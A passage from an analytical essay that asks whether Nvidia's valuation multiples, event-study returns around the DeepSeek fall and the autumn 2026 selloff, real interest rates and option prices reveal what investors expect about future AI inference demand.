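Someone who knew only the value of these companies couldn't tell whether the world would make 15 million chips or 10 billion. Even a precise count would leave the total computing power uncertain, because a chip made in 2035 will presumably do far more than an H100.

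The same ambiguity affects any test of the thousandfold forecast against Nvidia's price. If that forecast is right, and spending on training keeps pace with inference, the world will spend about $11.7 trillion a year on AI infrastructure in ten years. In the autumn of 2025 Nvidia was earning profit at a yearly rate equal to 38% of that year's $337 billion of spending. A steady profit of $400 billion would be 3.4% of the future total. An investor who believed in the thousandfold rise could therefore still find the December 4 price fair, if they expected competitors to reduce Nvidia's profit from 38% of spending to 3.4%. So could an investor who expected Nvidia to keep its 38% and spending to level off at about $1.05 trillion, roughly three times the 2025 figure.

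A share price can also be an average over scenarios, as the LessWrong post acknowledges. If most investors think AI is hype but allow a small chance that Nvidia's owners will end up with an enormous share of the world's wealth, that chance could account for most of Nvidia's share price. The post ultimately expresses doubt that share prices can yield concrete predictions.

### Why is Nvidia's multiple so low?

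A forward earnings multiple is a share price divided by the earnings per share that analysts expect over the next year. In the growth formula, this multiple equals 1 ÷ (r − g). At a discount rate of 10%, a multiple of 10 implies no growth, 20 implies 5% a year and 30 implies 6.7%.

Nvidia's multiples fell very quickly in the autumn of 2026:

| Date in 2026 | Price ÷ earnings of the past year | Price ÷ earnings expected next year |
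|---|---|---|
| October 6 | 34 | – |
| November 8 | – | 13 |
| November 20 | 15 | 8.2 |
| December 4 | 16.5 | About 9 |

The November 8 figure comes from Duprey (2026), *Why Nvidia at 13 Times Expected Earnings Still Isn't Cheap*. The last row assumes expected earnings haven't changed since November 20. Since 2014, Nvidia has traded at a median of 45 times past earnings, according to Phillips.

At the end of 2025, Nvidia's share price relative to expected earnings was in the middle of the range for its industry. Nvidia and TSMC traded at very roughly 25 times expected earnings, AMD and Broadcom at more than 30, and Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta at between 20 and 30. Micron, the memory maker, was at about 10. By November 20, 2026, Nvidia's ratio had dropped below those of AMD, Broadcom and the four cloud and internet companies, and only Micron's was lower among the eight companies that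 Phillips compared.

Investors paid more for each dollar of expected earnings at Broadcom and AMD than at Nvidia, though all three depend on much the same data-centre spending. Doubts that AI demand would last may have lowered the multiples of all AI chip companies, but they can't explain why Nvidia's is near the bottom of the group.

Expected competition explains the ranking better, because a customer that Nvidia loses may go to AMD, or to Broadcom, which helps Google design its own chips. Competition that forced down prices would also hurt Nvidia badly, even if it sold as many chips as before. In the latest quarter, Nvidia spent 33 cents of each dollar of revenue on costs and kept 67 cents as operating profit. If it cut prices by 30% with costs and volume unchanged, the 67 cents would fall to 37, a drop of 45%. That is close to the 43% drop in profit that the December 4 share price allows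 for. On this reading, investors could expect inference to grow enormously, helped by cheaper chips, and still pay little for Nvidia shares.

A low multiple can also mean that profits are at a cyclical peak. Suppose a memory maker will earn $20 billion next year, during a shortage, and $8 billion a year after that. At a discount rate of 10%, the company is worth $91 billion, or 4.5 times next year's earnings. A year later it is worth $80 billion, but its multiple has risen to 10. Memory shares therefore tend to look cheapest just before profits collapse, which probably explains much of why Micron is at the bottom of the list.

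Investors may think that Nvidia now belongs in the same category. Suppose they see only two possible futures. In the first, profit reaches $400 billion and then grows by 3% a year, which makes the company worth $5.7 trillion today. In the second, profit reaches $400 billion for one year, falls to $100 billion and then grows by 3% a year, which makes it worth $1.7 trillion. The December 4 price would then imply a 42% chance of the first, down from near certainty in October.

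Nvidia also has problems of its own that are hard to separate from competition, including the accounting inquiry and a scandal over its chief executive's conduct. Tully (2026), in *Jensen Huang’s downfall cut Nvidia’s P/E by a third*, suggests that Huang had kept Nvidia's chips from becoming a commodity, and that losing him could justify the entire $2 trillion fall in the company's value by then. Huang has since returned, but with much less authority over regulators and politicians.

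TSMC's share price would be a better gauge of expected demand than Nvidia's, because TSMC makes chips for Nvidia and most of Nvidia's rivals. If Google's chips replaced Nvidia's, TSMC would lose little. A low multiple at TSMC would therefore be harder to attribute to competition between chip designers, although it could reflect investors' worries about a conflict over Taiwan.

The cloud companies' multiples are the least informative. Most of their profit still comes from advertising, shopping and older cloud services, and their earnings overstate the cash available to shareholders. For example, a company that reports a profit of $100 billion after $40 billion of depreciation, and spends $170 billion on new data centres, uses up $30 billion of cash. Even if its multiple is 25, similar to a chip maker's, investors are paying for cash that the company will generate only if the data centres succeed.

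### The case against using share prices

In early 2023 the economists Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and J. Zachary Mazlish argued that it was futile to use share prices to infer when investors expected transformative AI, meaning AI that would dramatically speed up economic growth or cause human extinction. They thought interest rates were a better guide.

Their main objection was that shares pay off only if the technology turns out well. An investor who expects AI to kill everyone has no reason to pay more for Nvidia shares, however many chips the company sells first. This objection matters less for a ten-year forecast of inference demand. If investors saw a 10% chance that all shares would become worthless, every company's share price would be about 10% lower, which would not affect a comparison between companies.

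Even very successful AI might not enrich shareholders. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish pointed out that OpenAI capped its investors' profits at the time, and that a government might nationalise a company whose technology became powerful enough. In the inference market, ordinary competition is a more immediate reason shareholders might not profit, as in the example of the two imaginary chip makers.

Their most technical objection concerns the discount rate. Faster economic growth raises future profits, but it also raises interest rates, because people who expect to be much richer have less reason to save. A simple model sets r = ρ + γ × g. Here ρ covers impatience and risk, and γ measures how strongly people prefer steady spending over time. For a company that grows with the economy, the growth formula then becomes

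value = E ÷ (ρ + (γ − 1) × g)

If γ is above one, faster growth lowers the value. With ρ at 4%:

| Growth of the economy | Value ÷ earnings if γ = 2 | Value ÷ earnings if γ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 2% a year | 17 | 33 |
| 6% a year | 10 | 100 |

Economists dispute the size of γ, so a fall in share prices could in principle be a sign that investors expect more from AI.

One reader replied that this problem, too, disappears if we compare AI companies with other companies, since all of them face the same interest rates. Todd's comparison of multiples does this. The same reader noted that nobody can observe what Nvidia would be worth without an AI boom. This was a serious difficulty in early 2023, when gaming still brought in a large part of Nvidia's revenue. It is now minor for Nvidia but still serious for Microsoft and Amazon.

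Another reply defended share prices by arguing that professional investors have more reason to get relative share prices right than to get interest rates right. A fund manager earns a bonus for correctly picking Nvidia over Intel, but earns nothing for telling clients to spend their savings because the world may end soon, even if the warning is right.

Chow, Halperin and Mazlish also asked which company's shares to look at, since the one that develops transformative AI might not be listed. Anthropic is now listed, though OpenAI still isn't, and Anthropic's shares don't simply follow those of the suppliers. On December 4 they rose more than 4% to a record while shares in all seven of the largest US technology companies fell, according to trend.at's *US-Börsen mit deutlichen Abschlägen vor dem Wochenende* (2026).

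A lab's price can imply far more growth than Nvidia's. Suppose Anthropic is worth $2 trillion, a figure from press coverage of its share offering. To return 10% a year, it would have to be worth $3.2 trillion in five years. At 20 times earnings, that requires an annual profit of $161 billion. With a 25% profit margin, its revenue would have to be about $640 billion, eight times its annualized revenue of $81 billion in October 2026.

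In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent 55 cents of each dollar of revenue on compute, and it would have to cut that to about 40 cents to reach such a margin. If each dollar spent on compute also bought 1.4 times as much as the year before, Anthropic would use 31 times as much compute in 2031 as in 2026, almost doubling its use every year. That rate would produce roughly a thousandfold rise in ten years, but this calculation covers only one company and five years. Some of the growth could come at the expense of OpenAI and Google, and less than a third of Anthropic's compute recently went to serving customers.

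## What do market reactions, interest rates and options add?

The growth that a share price implies depends on a discount rate and future margins that nobody can observe. Both usually change little from one day to the next, so a sudden move after a piece of news can show what investors learned, even if the price itself doesn't show what they believe. Economists measure such moves with an event study, which subtracts the return that the share would normally have had given what the whole market did:

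abnormal return = actual return − beta × market return

On November 20, 2026, Nvidia fell 14% and the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, fell 2.95% (Phillips 2026, *Nvidia Stock Just Lost $900 Billion in Its Worst Week Since 2008*). If Nvidia normally moves 1.6 times as much as the index (a beta of 1.6), it would have fallen 4.7%, which leaves an abnormal return of −9.3%. With a beta of 1.1, the abnormal return was −10.8%. Nvidia had been worth about $3.55 trillion the evening before, so news about Nvidia itself accounted for roughly $330–380 billion of the $500 billion its shareholders lost that day.

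The method works only if the news surprised investors and nothing else important happened at the same time. Neither condition fully held in the two episodes most directly relevant to AI chip demand.

### The DeepSeek fall

Nvidia's shares fell 16.97% on January 27, 2025, from $142.62 to $118.42 (Ehsan, 2026, *Nvidia Just Had Its Worst 5 Days Since 2022*). The S&P 500 fell about 1.5%, so Nvidia's abnormal return, the part not explained by the wider market's fall, was between −14% and −16%. Investors were reacting to R1, a cheap reasoning model from DeepSeek that performed nearly as well as OpenAI's best.

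Broadcom fell about as much as Nvidia, and two American power producers, Vistra and Constellation, each fell by more than 20%. Apple and Meta rose. Investors apparently expected AI to need fewer chips and less electricity, which would help companies that use AI and hurt those that supply its chips and power.

Investors didn't have to be very pessimistic about demand to sell Nvidia shares. If they thought that DeepSeek's methods would make AI ten times as efficient, and that Nvidia's value would change in proportion to the computing that customers bought, a 15% fall in that value implies a price elasticity of demand of 0.93. If they expected only a threefold gain in efficiency, the implied elasticity is 0.85. An investor who had assumed an elasticity of one would have had to lower that estimate only slightly. But investors may also have worried that labs would spend less on training if rivals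 could copy their models cheaply.

The market's delayed reaction to DeepSeek's R1 is hard to reconcile with the view that prices reflect public information at once. DeepSeek had described R1's base model in December and released R1 itself on January 20. An event study of the release day alone would have missed the reaction entirely.

Demand for chips kept growing. Nvidia's quarterly revenue rose from $39.3 billion around the time of the DeepSeek fall to $115.8 billion in the quarter to October 2026. Ehsan writes that the shares recovered once buyers decided that more efficient AI would increase demand for chips. The growth in revenue doesn't prove that efficiency raised demand, because models also became far more useful over the same period. Although revenue almost tripled, the shares closed at about $138.80 on December 4, 2026, slightly below their price before the fall.

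### The autumn of 2026

Nvidia lost almost half its value between October 6 and November 20, 2026, while its results and guidance beat expectations. The table divides the fall and what followed into shorter periods. Prices marked "about" are calculated from market values or percentage changes.

| Period | Share price | Change | News during the period |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 6 to November 3 | About $240 to $206.69 | −14% | Correction of OpenAI's reported revenue |
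| November 3 to 10 | $206.69 to $168.89 | −18% | Board investigation of Jensen Huang, chips reaching China, high inflation |
| November 10 to 19 | $168.89 to about $146 | −14% | Huang's resignation, strong results, a civil inquiry, Anthropic's listing |
| November 20 | About $146 to $125.53 | −14% | Report that regulators were examining Nvidia's accounts |
| November 20 to December 1 | $125.53 to $154.57 | +23% | Huang's return |
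| December 1 to 4 | $154.57 to about $138.80 | −10% | Reports that OpenAI had missed its revenue targets |
| December 4 to 7 | About $138.80 to $131.40 | −5% | Delayed quarterly filing |

The fall in early November was mostly specific to Nvidia. AMD's shares rose over the same five sessions and Broadcom's were flat, according to Ehsan. If investors had lost confidence in AI demand, or had sold mainly because of inflation, those shares should have fallen too. According to one report that week, at least $7.5 billion of Nvidia hardware had reached Chinese companies since 2023. Nvidia's value fell by about $913 billion, more than 100 times as much, so investors must have been worried about far more than losing those sales.

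Between November 11 and November 20, the S&P 500 lost 8.8%, the more technology-heavy Nasdaq 100 lost 11.2%, and Nvidia lost 29%. If Nvidia's beta is 1.6, the market's decline accounts for about 14 percentage points of Nvidia's fall, and the other 15 are specific to Nvidia. If its beta is 1.1, the split is 10 and 19. Between a third and a half of Nvidia's fall was therefore part of the wider decline.

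The possible causes of the wider decline overlapped, so share prices alone can't separate them. October's inflation was higher than forecast, which made higher interest rates more likely. Tangermann (2026), in *The Federal Government Is Investigating Nvidia for “Accounting Issues”*, blames growing doubts that spending on AI would pay off, but bases this on little more than the timing. Anthropic had also listed its shares two days before the market's sharp fall on November 20. Some investors may have owned Nvidia only because they couldn't buy shares in a leading lab. If they sold Nvidia to buy Anthropic, Nvidia's price would fall without any change in expected demand for chips.

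Nvidia's good results on November 17 did little to help. Raising the growth forecast from 70% to 75% added only 3% to the next fiscal year's expected revenue, so even an investor who believed the new forecast had little reason to pay much more for the shares. That investor also had many reasons to worry about who would run the company.

The report about Nvidia's accounts came on the afternoon of November 20. Investigators at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) were looking at possible accounting issues, but the inquiry was at an early stage and might not lead to charges, according to Dina (2026), in *SEC examines Nvidia accounting as shares log longest slide since 2008*. Phillips points out that Nvidia's shares fell 8% the day after it disclosed an earlier SEC inquiry in February 2002, and 81% within a year, although the SEC closed the case without a fine. The 8% fall is the more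 useful comparison because technology shares collapsed in 2002, so most of the 81% fall probably had little to do with the inquiry.

Huang's return is a partial test of how much his departure had mattered. Nvidia's shares rebounded by almost 38% from their low of $124.50 before falling again, according to *Nvidia-Aktie nach +20%* (2026). Demand for inference did not change by a comparable amount in those few days. But other technology shares were recovering too, as dpa-AFX's *Aktien New York Schluss* (2026) reported on December 1, so Huang's return can't explain the whole rebound.

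Share price moves on December 4 give more evidence about demand. Nvidia fell 7.8%, which Inquisitr's *Nvidia delays quarterly report over Jensen Huang probe, shares fall 7.8%* (2026) linked to the company's first missed filing deadline since 2006. However, Bomey (2026), in *Nvidia acknowledges "material weaknesses in its internal control over financial reporting"*, reported the delay more than an hour after the market closed. Some investors may have guessed that the filing would be late, but *Nvidia nach Jensen Huangs Anhörung* (2026) mentions another cause: reports that OpenAI's revenue had fallen short of its own expectations. OpenAI has promised to buy far more computing than it can yet afford, so weak sales there threaten both chip makers and cloud companies. The seven largest US technology companies all fell that day while Anthropic rose, which suggests that investors expected OpenAI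 to lose business to Anthropic and were less sure that it could pay its suppliers.

The first clear reaction to the delayed filing came on Monday, December 7, when Nvidia fell another 5.3% in early trading, to about $131.40, according to Dow Jones' *Nvidia Shares Extend Losses as Accounts, Huang Future in Focus* (2026). By then the company had lost about $2.4 trillion in market value since its October peak. Much of that loss came from doubts about Nvidia's management and accounts, so not all of the fall reflects a lower forecast of AI use.

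### What interest rates should do before a boom

Interest rates on government debt don't depend on who runs Nvidia. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, therefore look at real interest rates, which are rates after subtracting inflation. People who expect to be dead in 20 years have as little reason to save as people who expect to be much richer. If many people thought either was likely, borrowers would have to offer higher real rates to attract savings. With a term for extinction added, the earlier formula for interest rates becomes

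r = ρ + δ + γ × g

where ρ now covers only impatience, δ is the yearly chance of extinction, and g and γ are growth and the preference for steady spending, as before. With ρ at 1%, no risk of extinction and γ at one, growth of 2% a year gives a real rate of 3%, and growth of 30% gives 31%. Chow and colleagues use 30% as their threshold for transformative AI.

An uncertain boom has a much smaller effect. If the economy explodes or everyone dies, money repaid in 30 years is worth almost nothing to the lender. A 10% chance of such an outcome therefore lowers the price of a 30-year bond by about 10%, which is only about a third of a percentage point for each year of the bond's life:

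| Chance of explosive growth or extinction well before the bond matures | Rise in the 30-year real interest rate |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.35 percentage points |
| 20% | 0.74 percentage points |
| 50% | 2.3 percentage points |

Interest rates can thus rule out widespread confidence in a coming explosion, but if investors saw only a 10% or 20% chance of one, the effect on rates could easily go unnoticed among the other things that move them.

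Chow and colleagues compared real rates on inflation-linked bonds in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia with later economic growth to show that the theory fits past data. Higher rates tended to come before faster growth over the next 10, 15 and 20 years. This evidence is weaker than it looks because the periods overlap and the bonds have existed for only a few decades. The economists also found a similar relationship using surveys of expected inflation in 89 countries. None of these countries was growing at close to 30% a year, so applying the relationship to transformative AI requires a large extrapolation.

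When Chow and colleagues first made the argument, the ten-year real rate in the United States was 1.6%. They concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely within 30 to 50 years or markets were badly underestimating it. On December 4, 2026, the ten-year government bond yielded 5.01% before inflation. If investors expect inflation of 2.5% a year over the decade, the real rate is about 2.5%. If they expect 3.5%, which consumers forecast for the next year only, the real rate is about 1.5%. Neither rate is high enough to suggest that most investors expect explosive growth.

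A thousandfold rise in inference wouldn't need explosive economic growth. By the earlier calculations, it would cost customers about 4% of current world output. If the benefits only just covered that cost, they would add roughly 0.4 percentage points a year to growth over ten years. With γ between one and two, real rates would rise by 0.4 to 0.8 percentage points. Government borrowing could move rates by as much, so today's rates are compatible with either a thousandfold rise or a much smaller one.

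### What happens to bonds when a lab releases a model

In *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r\*?*, Christensen and Rudebusch (2026) tested whether AI could explain the recent rise in the natural real interest rate, the level that would prevail once temporary shocks had passed. Many estimates of this rate have risen by about one percentage point since 2020. They added up how much four such estimates moved in the three days around each major AI release. The estimates fell by a total of 0.23 to 0.35 points, so AI news had lowered them rather than raised them.

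*Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2026) studies 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. Long-term yields typically began to fall 10 to 15 trading days before a release, perhaps because outside testers already had the model, and stayed lower for about six weeks. The average fall exceeded 0.1 percentage points at some maturities.

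Andrews and Farboodi checked whether this could be chance by measuring yields around 5,000 sets of random dates from the same years. After they corrected for testing many bonds at once, the result was statistically significant for a window of 15 trading days either side of a release, but not for one of 30. They also used forecasts from the website Metaculus to identify 17 releases after which people expected general AI sooner. The falls in yields were concentrated around those releases and were statistically significant there in both windows.

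This is the opposite of what the savings argument predicts for good news about growth. If the simple theory is right, each release lowered expected growth in consumption by about 0.05 percentage points a year, or made an extreme outcome less likely. Over 30 releases, the first reading adds up to 1.5 points, which would wipe out most of the growth that rich countries normally expect. Andrews and Farboodi themselves find these numbers surprisingly large and consider other explanations:

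- AI may enrich people who own shares while threatening the wages of those who don't. Workers would then save more, and safe rates could fall while the economy boomed. In Caleb Maresca's model, which Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) describes, growth rises from 2% to 11% a year and the safe rate falls to nearly zero.
- Faster growth would make US government debt safer by raising tax revenue much more than spending. Hanno Lustig, with Kung and Paron, in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, estimates that an extra 0.1 points of yearly productivity growth would add $1.3 trillion to the value of the debt and could lower yields by about 0.7 points. But Andrews and Farboodi found no matching fall in the price of insurance against a US default.
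- The kind of model may matter. Daniel Björkegren's *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) found that yields fell after releases of closed models and rose after releases of open ones, so a study that combines the two could find little effect.

The first explanation damages the original argument most, because it means that low interest rates are compatible even with very fast growth. If Maresca is right, a boom would instead affect the extra return investors demand from shares, which rises from 6% to over 20% in the model. Discount rates that high would also lower share prices, making investors look pessimistic about growth.

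Companies' investment suggests higher expectations of growth than bond yields do. Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, start from the $380 billion that the five largest US technology firms spent on capital projects in 2025. They argue that the firms risk bankruptcy unless profits grow to match, and infer that the firms expect fast economic growth but are very uncertain about it. However, as with Meta's data centres, heavy investment doesn't prove that a firm thinks a boom is likely.

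Andrews and Farboodi also looked at Nvidia's shares and found no clear reaction to the releases. That could mean investors had already priced in steady progress, but the test is weak. If Nvidia's shares typically move 3% a day, chance alone would produce an average move of about 4% over 30 separate windows of 60 trading days. An effect smaller than about 8% would be hard to distinguish from noise, and the study's windows overlap, which makes detection even harder.

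### Looking for the boom in option prices

A share price averages over every possible future, so it can hide a small chance of an enormous gain. Option prices can reveal that chance. A call option gives its owner the right to buy a share at a fixed price, the strike price, up to a certain date.

Suppose one share has an equal chance of being worth $90 or $110, and another has a 10% chance of being worth $550 and a 90% chance of being worth $50. Both are worth $100 on average. An option to buy the first share at $300 is worthless, while the same option on the second share is worth about $25, because it has a 10% chance of paying $250.

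Traders can also work backwards from option prices to probabilities. If an option to buy at $300 costs $2.00 and one to buy at $310 costs $1.60, a trader can buy the first and sell the second for a net 40 cents. The pair pays $10 if the share ends above $310, so the prices imply roughly a 4% chance of that. Repeating the calculation at many strike prices gives a probability for each range of share prices.

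These aren't investors' actual beliefs, because option prices include a charge for risk. A dollar is worth more to investors in a slump, when they have lost money elsewhere, than in a boom. They will therefore pay more than fair odds for an option that pays off in a slump, and less for one that pays off in a boom. The share from the first section, which sold for $52 and could be worth $400, $100 or $20 in ten years, shows how large the difference can be:

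| Outcome | Value of the share | Chance investors believe in | Chance that option prices might imply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boom | $400 | 20% | 6% |
| Steady growth | $100 | 50% | 43% |
| Disappointment | $20 | 30% | 51% |

Both columns of chances are consistent with a price of $52. The first column gives the earlier average of $136, which is discounted at 10% a year, and the second gives an average of $77, which is discounted at the safe rate of 4%. An analyst who treated the option-implied chances as investors' real beliefs would conclude that investors had almost dismissed a boom, when they actually gave it a one-in-five chance.

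The same problem affects estimates of crashes. In 1996, Jens Jackwerth and Mark Rubinstein showed that after the 1987 stock market crash, S&P 500 option prices implied that a fall of about 36% in a year was ten times as likely as under the usual bell-curve model of returns. Investors might have thought another crash was that likely, or they might have been willing to overpay for protection against one.

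Even long-dated options on a single company's shares rarely last more than about three years. For a share that typically moves by 50% a year, and a safe interest rate of 4%, the standard option-pricing formula gives an 11% chance that the share at least doubles over two years and a 23% chance that it loses at least half its value. An investor who thought a doubling much more likely than 11% could buy call options and risk only the price of the options.

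For Nvidia in late 2026, the chance of the share price halving would also reflect the risk that its accounts are wrong or that Huang leaves. Options on an index of chip companies would be less exposed to those risks and depend more on demand for AI. But if the inference boom came in 2031, an option expiring in 2029 could still be worthless.
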